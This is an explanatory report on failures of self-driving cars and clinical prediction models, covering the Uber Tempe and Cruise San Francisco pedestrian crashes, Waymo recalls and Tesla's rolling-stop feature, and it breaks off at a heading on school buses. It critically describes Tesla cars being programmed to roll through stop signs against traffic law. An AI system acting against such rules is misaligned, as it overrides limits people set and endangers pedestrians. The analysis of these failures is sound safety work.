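# Failures of self-driving cars and clinical AI in use: what they show about specification, data and misalignment

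## How driving and clinical systems are built, and how their failures are examined

Self-driving cars and clinical prediction models are AI systems that already make or shape decisions about people's safety. A self-driving car steers and brakes on public roads with nobody at the controls. A clinical prediction model uses a patient's records or scans to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition or will soon develop it. Self-driving cars have hit pedestrians and driven past stopped school buses, and clinical models have missed patients with sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Roads and hospitals had investigators, regulators and researchers long before AI, and they have publicly examined many of these failures.

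### From sensors to brakes

Driving software has traditionally worked as a chain of steps, repeated many times a second. Cameras record colour and shape, radar measures distance and speed, and on many vehicles lidar maps the surrounding surfaces in three dimensions by timing the return of laser pulses. The software combines these readings and sorts the objects it finds into categories that its designers chose in advance, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. It tracks each object over time to estimate its speed and heading, and from these it predicts where the object will be over the next few seconds. The prediction also depends on the category, because pedestrians, cyclists and cars move differently.

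The planning software then compares several possible paths for the car and gives each a penalty, which is very high for a likely collision and lower for harsh braking, leaving the lane or losing time. It picks the path with the lowest penalty, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. An early mistake carries through to the later stages. If the software classifies the person at the kerb as a drifting plastic bag, the car may not brake even if the planner works correctly.

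Newer systems learn several of these steps together in one large neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to turn sensor readings into a planned path, often by imitating recorded human driving. This removes some of the hand-written categories and penalties, but it can also make a crash harder for investigators to explain, because the logs may not contain an explicit label such as "plastic bag".

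Many cars that steer themselves still need a driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. At Level 2 the car controls speed and steering at the same time, but the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the person's role as "You Drive, You Monitor". Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task under stated conditions. At Level 3 the person must be ready to take over when the system asks. At Level 4 the occupants are only passengers, but the system works only in limited areas. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), a briefing for US legislators, Level 4 taxis were running in certain cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas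 by mid-2025, and nobody had deployed Level 5, which would drive anywhere.

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work. When an automated system cannot or should not continue, it is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. A car that stops in a live traffic lane may have reached this condition and still block an ambulance.

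### From records to an alert

Developers build a clinical prediction model from the records of past patients, which include ages, vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and sometimes images. They give each patient a target label, the answer that the model must learn to predict, such as "developed sepsis within twelve hours". Records usually show what somebody tested, diagnosed or billed for, rather than the illness itself, so the label is often a compromise. Developers may use a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

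In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For each new patient, the trained model produces a score, say between 0 and 1. The hospital or the vendor picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert to a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms.

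Researchers describe the result with a few standard measures. Take an invented hospital where a model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No alert | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the illness is. If the same model is used on a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 are ill, and it still flags 60% of them and raises false alarms for 10% of everyone else, it produces 12 true alerts and 98 false ones. Its positive predictive value drops to 11%.

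The third measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well patient; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs of an ill and a well patient. In 60 × 810 = 48,600 of them, only the ill patient got an alert, so the model ranked the pair correctly. In 40 × 90 = 3,600, only the well patient did, so the model ranked the pair wrongly. The ranking of the remaining pairs depends on the exact scores, which the table does not give, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96. A vendor could therefore quote an AUC above 0.9 for a model that misses four in ten ill patients at the threshold the ward uses.

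Similar arithmetic applies to pedestrian detection in cars, where a missed pedestrian may lead to a collision and a false alarm makes the car brake hard for no reason.

### Four routes to the same wrong output

A system's specification is everything that defines what it should do. It includes the system's objective, training target, categories, rules, thresholds and assumptions about use. A specification error is a fault in the specification that leads a system to do something its designers or the public did not want, even when it follows the specification correctly. Training data are unrepresentative when some of the people, places or situations the system meets in use are missing from the data, rarer than in use, or wrongly recorded. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not do so reliably elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the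 conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it.

These failures can look identical from the outside. For example, a model might give a thirty-year-old woman on a hospital ward with a dangerous infection a score of 0.1, far below the threshold for an alert. The developers may have trained the model to predict transfer to intensive care. Her ward can treat her where she is, so the model correctly predicted that nobody would move her, and the fault lies in the specification. Or the training records may have come almost entirely from patients over sixty, so the model never had enough examples of infection in younger people. The model may instead have come to rely on whether a doctor had ordered a certain blood test, which in the training hospital happened whenever somebody already suspected infection, and nobody has suspected it in her yet. Or the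 model may have worked well until last month, when the ward began taking temperatures every eight hours instead of every hour, and her latest reading is out of date.

The score is 0.1 under every explanation, but each calls for a different repair. Adding records from young patients, for example, would not fix a model trained on the wrong target. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator has to examine the label, who was in the training data, whether the score changes when only the blood-test order changes, and the model's accuracy before and after the change in routine. More than one explanation may be true. A shortcut often does no visible harm until conditions change, so both the shortcut and the change can contribute to the same failure.

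Outsiders usually lack the material for such checks. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to infer technical causes from public reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms from AI systems. They assigned an average of 3.8 technical causes to each of the first 41 incidents. They also classified each system's goal and methods. Across all these classifications, they could mark only 49% as "known" and marked the rest as "potential". Their method relies on expert judgement to fill the gaps, so the causes are best read as informed guesses.

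*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the broader term "accident" for a situation in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. The definition fits poorly where a company knew of a weakness and deployed the system anyway, since the harm was then hardly unexpected.

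The same paper sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. In the first group, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so harm would follow even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In the second, the designer could recognise good behaviour but could not check it often, so the system extrapolated badly from a few checked examples. In the third, the objective was right, but the training data was poor or the model was too simple for the job. The case of the woman on the ward belongs in the first group if the system's target was transfer to intensive care, because even a perfect learner with unlimited records would still have missed her.

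Amodei and colleagues argued that systems that only make recommendations typically have less potential for harm than systems with direct control, because people can step in. By that reasoning, a self-driving car has more potential for harm than a clinical alert. The argument holds for false alarms, which a nurse can dismiss, but it is weaker for missed cases, where she has no alert to question.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system is in effect optimised to do, or is trying to do, and what people want from it. Some authors use the word only for systems that have goals.

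### Who investigates, and with what powers

Two US federal agencies with very different powers examine crashes. The independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every US civil aviation accident and significant events on roads, railways and elsewhere. It determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations. Christopher Hart, a former chairman, said in a presentation that the board does not determine blame or liability and is "not a regulator, can only recommend". Its investigations are slow and thorough. When the board opened an investigation into school bus incidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the safety engineer Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one after 12 to 24 months.

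The NTSB has studied driving automation since a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and its completed cases include the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Others decide whether to act on its recommendations. After the Tempe crash, it asked the regulator, NHTSA, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated driving on public roads. In April 2026, the NTSB's public summary of its findings, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, still listed that recommendation as open and NHTSA's response as "unacceptable".

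NHTSA sets federal vehicle standards, investigates possible defects and can require a recall. Its investigations generally last 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. A recall is a formal filing that a vehicle or its software has a safety defect, and for automated cars the remedy is often a software update. Under an NHTSA order dating from 2021, named companies must also report certain crashes in which an automated or Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice seeking to renew the order's paperwork approval for three years, gives a deadline of five days for the most serious crashes and the middle of the following month for less serious ones involving automated driving systems.

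After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. It opened one covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Federal regulators examine cars mostly after they are on the road. Manufacturers test their own vehicles and certify that they meet federal standards, which mainly concern equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. NTSB's *Automated Vehicles* notes that NHTSA has set no minimum performance measures or test protocols for automated driving, so each developer writes its own. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's chief, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would seek comment on "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests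 to measure them, and officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends. For now, an investigator can judge a system only by traffic law, the company's own documents and the general prohibition on unreasonable risk, because there is no detailed federal description of good driving.

Clinical AI gets more of its scrutiny before sale than self-driving cars do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets AI devices onto the market by three routes: 510(k) clearance, for a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale; a De Novo request, for a new type of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. The agency's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

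Some clinical software needs none of these routes because the law does not count it as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, must offer recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for them. Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm is a device, partly because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time for such a review. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does oversee the tool if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. When developers claim the exemption, FDA recommends a description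 of the development data so that clinicians can judge whether the data resemble their own patients. Hospitals can therefore use some prediction models that no regulator has reviewed.

Much of the checking therefore falls to researchers, who do it through external validation, which means testing a model on patients or sites not used to develop it. They collect the model's scores at a new hospital, use a separate standard to decide which patients were really ill, and fill in a table like the one above. They need access to patient records, but they cannot make a vendor hand over its training data or code. A good study can establish how often a model fails at a given hospital and for which patients, but it may not show which of the possible causes was to blame.

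## Situations the design left out: two pedestrian crashes

A design leaves out a situation when the software lacks a category, an expected behaviour or a suitable response for something that happens on the road. This is a specification error. In a sensor fault, the car's instruments miss an object or measure it wrongly. A category can also exist but work poorly, perhaps because the training images showed too few people in dark coats. More images may fix a badly learned category, but they won't supply an expected behaviour that is missing from the design.

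Real crashes rarely have only one kind of cause. A test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged one along the road in 2023. Both designs lacked something they needed, and both cars also failed to keep track of a person their sensors could detect.

### Tempe: a person crossing away from a crosswalk

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo SUV fitted with the company's experimental self-driving system, struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The road had street lighting, and nothing blocked the view. The woman was crossing unlawfully, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber relied on an operator behind the wheel to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*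 (2019) tabulates what the software recorded. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then gave most objects a goal, the movement it expected from that kind of object in that place. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of travelling along the lane. A pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk got no goal, and neither did an "other" object, which the software treated as standing still. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the record of where the software had already detected it. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded that history and started again.

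| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
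| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Radar detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away and she was crossing the left-turn lanes. For most of the next four seconds, the software alternated between two wrong predictions. Each time it changed her label, it had no earlier positions for her, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software used that history and the goal associated with the label to predict that she would travel up the lane beside the car. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, although she was walking towards its lane throughout.

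A second and a half before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the software had just relabelled her "other". It planned to steer around her on the right, which would have suited a fixed obstacle, but she was walking from left to right. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and it could no longer steer around her. Only then did the software first register an emergency.

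Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second, a rate engineers call jerk. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alarm prompted her to. Uber said it was worried that the experimental system would detect a hazard that did not exist and make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid it.

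After that second, the car would brake hard only if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The alarm therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, the operator took the wheel almost at the moment of contact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed by about 6 mph from its peak speed, mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

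A rough calculation, separate from the NTSB's work, suggests that immediate braking might have slowed the car to about 18 mph before impact. When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Under constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*, speed falls from *u* to *v* according to *v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared gives *v*² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22 ≈ 64, so *v* is about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph. At that speed the car has roughly a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph.

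The estimate ignores the lag in the brakes and the limit on jerk, the rate at which braking can build up. With a limit of 5 m/s² each second, braking would not reach 7 m/s² in the time available, and the car would still hit her at about 35 mph. With the looser limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, it would hit her at about 24 mph. If the system had recognised her four seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 80 metres away, steady braking at about 2.6 m/s² would have stopped it before it reached her.

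The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not give one system priority over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a test-track trial by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom supports its results. In that trial, the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

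Both an omission in the design and poor recognition seem to have contributed to the crash. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, attributes the failure to recognise the woman to the place where she crossed, because "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That explanation seems incomplete, because the software could use a person's measured speed to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. It never labelled her one, which suggests that recognition was weak too, perhaps because a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist. Better recognition alone might have saved her. But the rule that discarded her past positions and the missing goal were both design choices, and together they left the software with no other way to predict her path when recognition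 failed.

After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point along the road. The company also phased out the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and worked with Volvo so that the factory system could stay on. It then reran the crash data through its September 2018 software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking in time to avoid her. Uber ran this test itself, and because it had changed many things at once, the result does not show which repair mattered most. The company also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. That is weak evidence about false alarms at the 45 mph it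 had allowed in Tempe.

The situation was easy to foresee. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Uber had trained them to expect jaywalkers but had left jaywalkers out of its software. Where the woman crossed, the central reservation had brick paving that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

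### San Francisco: a person thrown into the lane

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its path. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two reports' timelines and drew harsher conclusions.

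The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both pulled away, and the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi had been tracking her for half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Its software predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, so it kept accelerating. Its speed rose from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane.

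The prediction was correct. She left the robotaxi's lane, walked in front of the Nissan and stopped there, apparently because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane before its driver fled.

Koopman argued that the robotaxi's acceleration was inconsistent with California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take "any other action" needed to protect that person. Cruise could dispute this, since the law allows alternatives to slowing down. Koopman's engineering argument does not depend on the law. A car that speeds up towards a person has less time to react if the person does something unexpected.

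The software had predicted paths for both the woman and the Nissan, and by 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, those paths were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own but, according to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, did not account for the woman and the Nissan hitting each other. After they collided, the software tracked her only intermittently. She landed face down about 6.5 metres ahead of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The robotaxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before contact and had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it reached her. By then the software was no longer tracking her as a pedestrian and was braking for "occupied space", an obstacle of unknown type.

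Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a car that waited until then to respond would have had to react instantly. Human drivers typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds even for a hazard they expect. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Its own figures suggest otherwise, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left the software about 2.1 seconds to recognise the danger and still brake in time. A human driver might well have needed longer at night, but companies promote self-driving cars partly for their quick reactions.

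Cruise's prediction software did not allow for a collision between two other road users. This looks like an omission in the design, but the software was a neural network trained on examples, so the gap could also reflect a lack of such collisions in its training data. The blacked-out passages make it hard for outsiders to tell which.

### How a minimal risk condition did harm

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, with the woman underneath. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again.

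Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, explains that the company designed its cars to respond to a collision according to who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. After some collisions the car would stay where it was, and after many others it would pull over out of traffic. The software located the impact using its most recent tracking data. Just before contact, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a less cautious response than a frontal one, and selected a stop in the outermost lane.

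The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place and drove on. It travelled about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman beneath it. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

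The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. The side of the road is usually safer than a traffic lane, where a stopped car blocks everyone else and may be hit from behind. But "minimal risk condition" describes where the car ends up, and getting there can be dangerous. Koopman noted that, despite the name, a condition can meet the SAE definition without having the lowest overall risk. In San Francisco the car had already stopped, and most of the remaining danger to the woman came from moving it.

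Koopman suggested that public pressure may have influenced the design. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded robotaxis that blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. The company's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. A short wait for their decision could have prevented the dragging.

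Better pedestrian recognition would not have solved this part of the problem, because Cruise's software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person when it chose a response to a collision. It needed to locate the pedestrian, and it had no suitable response when a person who had just been in front of the car disappeared from its tracking. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. That finding is harder for Cruise to answer than arguments about braking, because it does not depend on a split-second reaction.

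### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

In a public statement, Cruise blamed the hit-and-run driver, who had launched the woman into the path of a robotaxi that then "unavoidably struck her". Internally, staff called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Engineers asked whether the fleet should stop driving until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event, and he and the chief operating officer kept the cars on the road.

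Koopman accepted that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. But he replied that other road users will often make mistakes near a robotaxi, and that it must respond reasonably to nearly all of them. For example, the woman might have noticed the Nissan in time and run back across the robotaxi's lane, and an accelerating car would have been poorly placed to respond to that too. He also argued that developers' opinions about what is realistic should not override methodical safety engineering.

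Koopman's argument is more convincing, at least about the dragging. The Nissan driver's actions explain why the woman was in the lane, but not why the stationary robotaxi moved off with her beneath it. The robotaxi needed a safe response to hitting a person and losing track of them, which didn't depend on knowing the bizarre sequence that led to this crash. The same response could be needed in other crashes, because people fall in front of cars for many other reasons.

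Cruise's recall filing also gives reason to doubt that the crash was a freak event. The company called it a "singular incident", but also estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software once in every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. The recall covered 950 copies of the driving system. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would cover 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years.

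Cruise told the public and regulators much less than it knew. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff briefed several agencies that day by playing a video, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, but in most meetings nobody mentioned that the car had moved again. The company kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but the evidence it reviewed did not establish that staff had intended to mislead them.

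The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, was more critical of how the company treated the public, which he thought had become intentionally misleading at some point. He also criticised the heavy redactions in the analysis by Exponent, a firm he described as known for working with defendants. But he objected to summarising the crash as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because that leaves out the human driver who hit her and fled.

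NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, and three caused injuries. In each collision the car had taken some avoiding action. The agency closed the case because Cruise had recalled the software for its behaviour after a collision and had since gone out of business. The recall did not address how the cars behaved before a collision, so the agency never fully answered its original question.

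### Whether the list can ever be complete

Uber had met jaywalkers on its route, so a careful review of its operators' experience would have put jaywalking on a list of situations to plan for. A similar list drawn from the company's driving record would probably have missed the Cruise crash. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles beforehand and, at its own estimated rate of recurrence, should have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such events over that distance.

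Longer driving records help, but the number of possible combinations of circumstances grows much faster than the miles driven. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a scene, such as whether it is dark, whether a person is lying down and whether another car has just braked, can combine in more than a billion ways. Most combinations make no difference to how a car should drive, but designers cannot always tell in advance which ones will, so they cannot show that any finite list of situations is complete.

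Designers therefore also rely on measures that work without identifying the situation. They can limit where and how fast the car drives, as Uber did when it restarted at 25 mph. A lower speed gives the car more time to react to anything, including situations the designers didn't list. They can also have the car avoid any solid object in its path, whatever its label, and record where the object has been. They can add a second, independent braking system, like the one Uber had switched off. Finally, they can have the car check for signs that something is wrong, even if it can't identify the problem. In the Cruise crash, the dragging ended because of a check on wheel speeds that had nothing to do with pedestrians.

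These measures have drawbacks. A car that brakes for every unknown object will sometimes brake for a plastic bag, and Uber introduced its one-second delay to prevent such needless manoeuvres. General fallbacks also rest on assumptions. Cruise's pullover was a fallback meant to make the car safer after collisions that nobody had described in detail, and it relied on the car locating the injured person correctly. Koopman proposed that after a crash a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. Such a car would sometimes block traffic while it waited for a remote operator, and its designers would still have to decide how long it should wait.

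## Wrong costs and rules in driving software

A self-driving car can detect everything around it, have a safe manoeuvre available and still pick a harmful one, if its planning software gives the possible paths the wrong penalties. Engineers also call these penalties costs, and a simple planner adds them up like this:

cost = (collision weight × chance of collision) + (delay weight × seconds lost) + (discomfort weight × harshness) + (rule weight × traffic rules broken)

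The weights set how much each item counts relative to the others. Engineers often choose them by hand and adjust them until the car drives acceptably in tests. A planner that learns from recorded driving makes the same trade-offs, but they may not appear as separate numbers, which makes them harder to find and correct.

Suppose an object blocks a car's lane on a narrow street, and the car can only get past by crossing a solid line. The weights, which are invented, are 1 per second of delay, 2 for discomfort and 20 for breaking a rule.

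| Path | Chance of collision | Seconds lost | Harshness | Rules broken | Cost if collision weight is 1,000 | Cost if collision weight is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 9 |
| Around, over the line | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 23 |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 34 | 34 |

The car steers around the object when the collision weight is 1,000, but drives straight into it when the weight is 10, because a near-certain collision then carries a lower penalty than crossing the line. The behavior changes at a weight of about 26. The car would drive the same way with either setting on an empty street, so a test there would not reveal the fault.

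A weight of 10 would be far too low for a wall but sensible for dry leaves or steam from a manhole. The penalty therefore has to depend on what the car would hit, so the planner relies on an earlier estimate of how much damage the collision would do. If that estimate is far too low for a solid object, the effect is the same as setting the weight too low.

The sum also treats breaking the law as a cost to be weighed against delay. In the example, stopping costs 4 plus the length of the wait in seconds, and crossing the line costs 24, so the car waits if it expects a delay of less than 20 seconds and crosses if it expects a longer one. That may be reasonable behind a broken-down van, but the law forbids passing a school bus while children are getting off, however long the wait.

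Designers can instead make a rule a hard constraint, so the software discards every path that breaks it before comparing the rest. But a car that may never cross a solid line could be stuck behind a parked lorry for hours. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's cars now cross a double line to get past a stopped delivery truck, as a person would, and the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Rules therefore need exceptions, and the software must be able to check when each one applies. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe was also a deliberate exception, meant to prevent needless braking.

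### The telephone pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt, and the car was damaged. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company told NHTSA that such a collision could occur only if four conditions held together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the surface the car could drive on.
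- The perception software gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Most poles stand behind a kerb, which the map marks as an edge. The car stays on its own side of that edge whatever score the pole gets. In the alley, the pole stood on the driveable surface, so the score mattered much more.

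Waymo did not define "damage score" in the filing or explain why the value was low. The score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the pole is a real version of the invented example. The perception software may have mistaken the pole for something flimsy, which would be a recognition error, or the designers may have set the scores too low for objects of that shape, which would be a specification error. In either case, the software had detected an object, since it gave it a score, and the car still drove into it.

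The recall covered 672 vehicles. Waymo updated their software to respond better to poles and added the missing road edges to its maps, and all the vehicles had both repairs by 6 June. The map repair helps only where somebody has mapped the pole properly, while the software repair should also help with poles put up since the map was made.

The recalled software went back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for two years before all four conditions coincided in a crash. The pole repair also seems to have been narrow. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles because those running software from before November 2024 could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Cars that had received the pole repair in June still had the barrier defect months later.

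### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to roll through stop signs, whereas Waymo never intended its cars to hit poles. The Tesla feature was part of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system. It let cars go through all-way stops, junctions where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to remove it.

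According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the feature worked only if the driver had turned it on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, but agreed to disable it after meetings with NHTSA in January 2022.

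Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue, because the car slowed down and continued only when the way was clear. His claim has some support, since a car travelling at 5.6 mph needs only about half a metre to stop once the brakes are fully on. Many human drivers also roll through empty junctions, often faster than that.

This defence is weak because the exception depended on the car's own perception. If the software failed to detect a child at the kerb, the condition "no pedestrians detected" was satisfied and the car kept rolling. A full stop gives the car and its driver more time to detect the child. It also protects people who wait to see a car stop before they step into the road.

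Even if the risk was tiny, Tesla had no authority to make the exception. State traffic laws require drivers to stop at a stop sign even when the junction looks empty. A company that finds the law too strict can ask legislators to change it, but Tesla in effect changed it for its own customers. The feature counts as a specification error under the definition used here only because the public, through its laws, wanted something different from what the designers wanted. NHTSA does not enforce state traffic law, but it could treat a design that broke the law as a safety defect.

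### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

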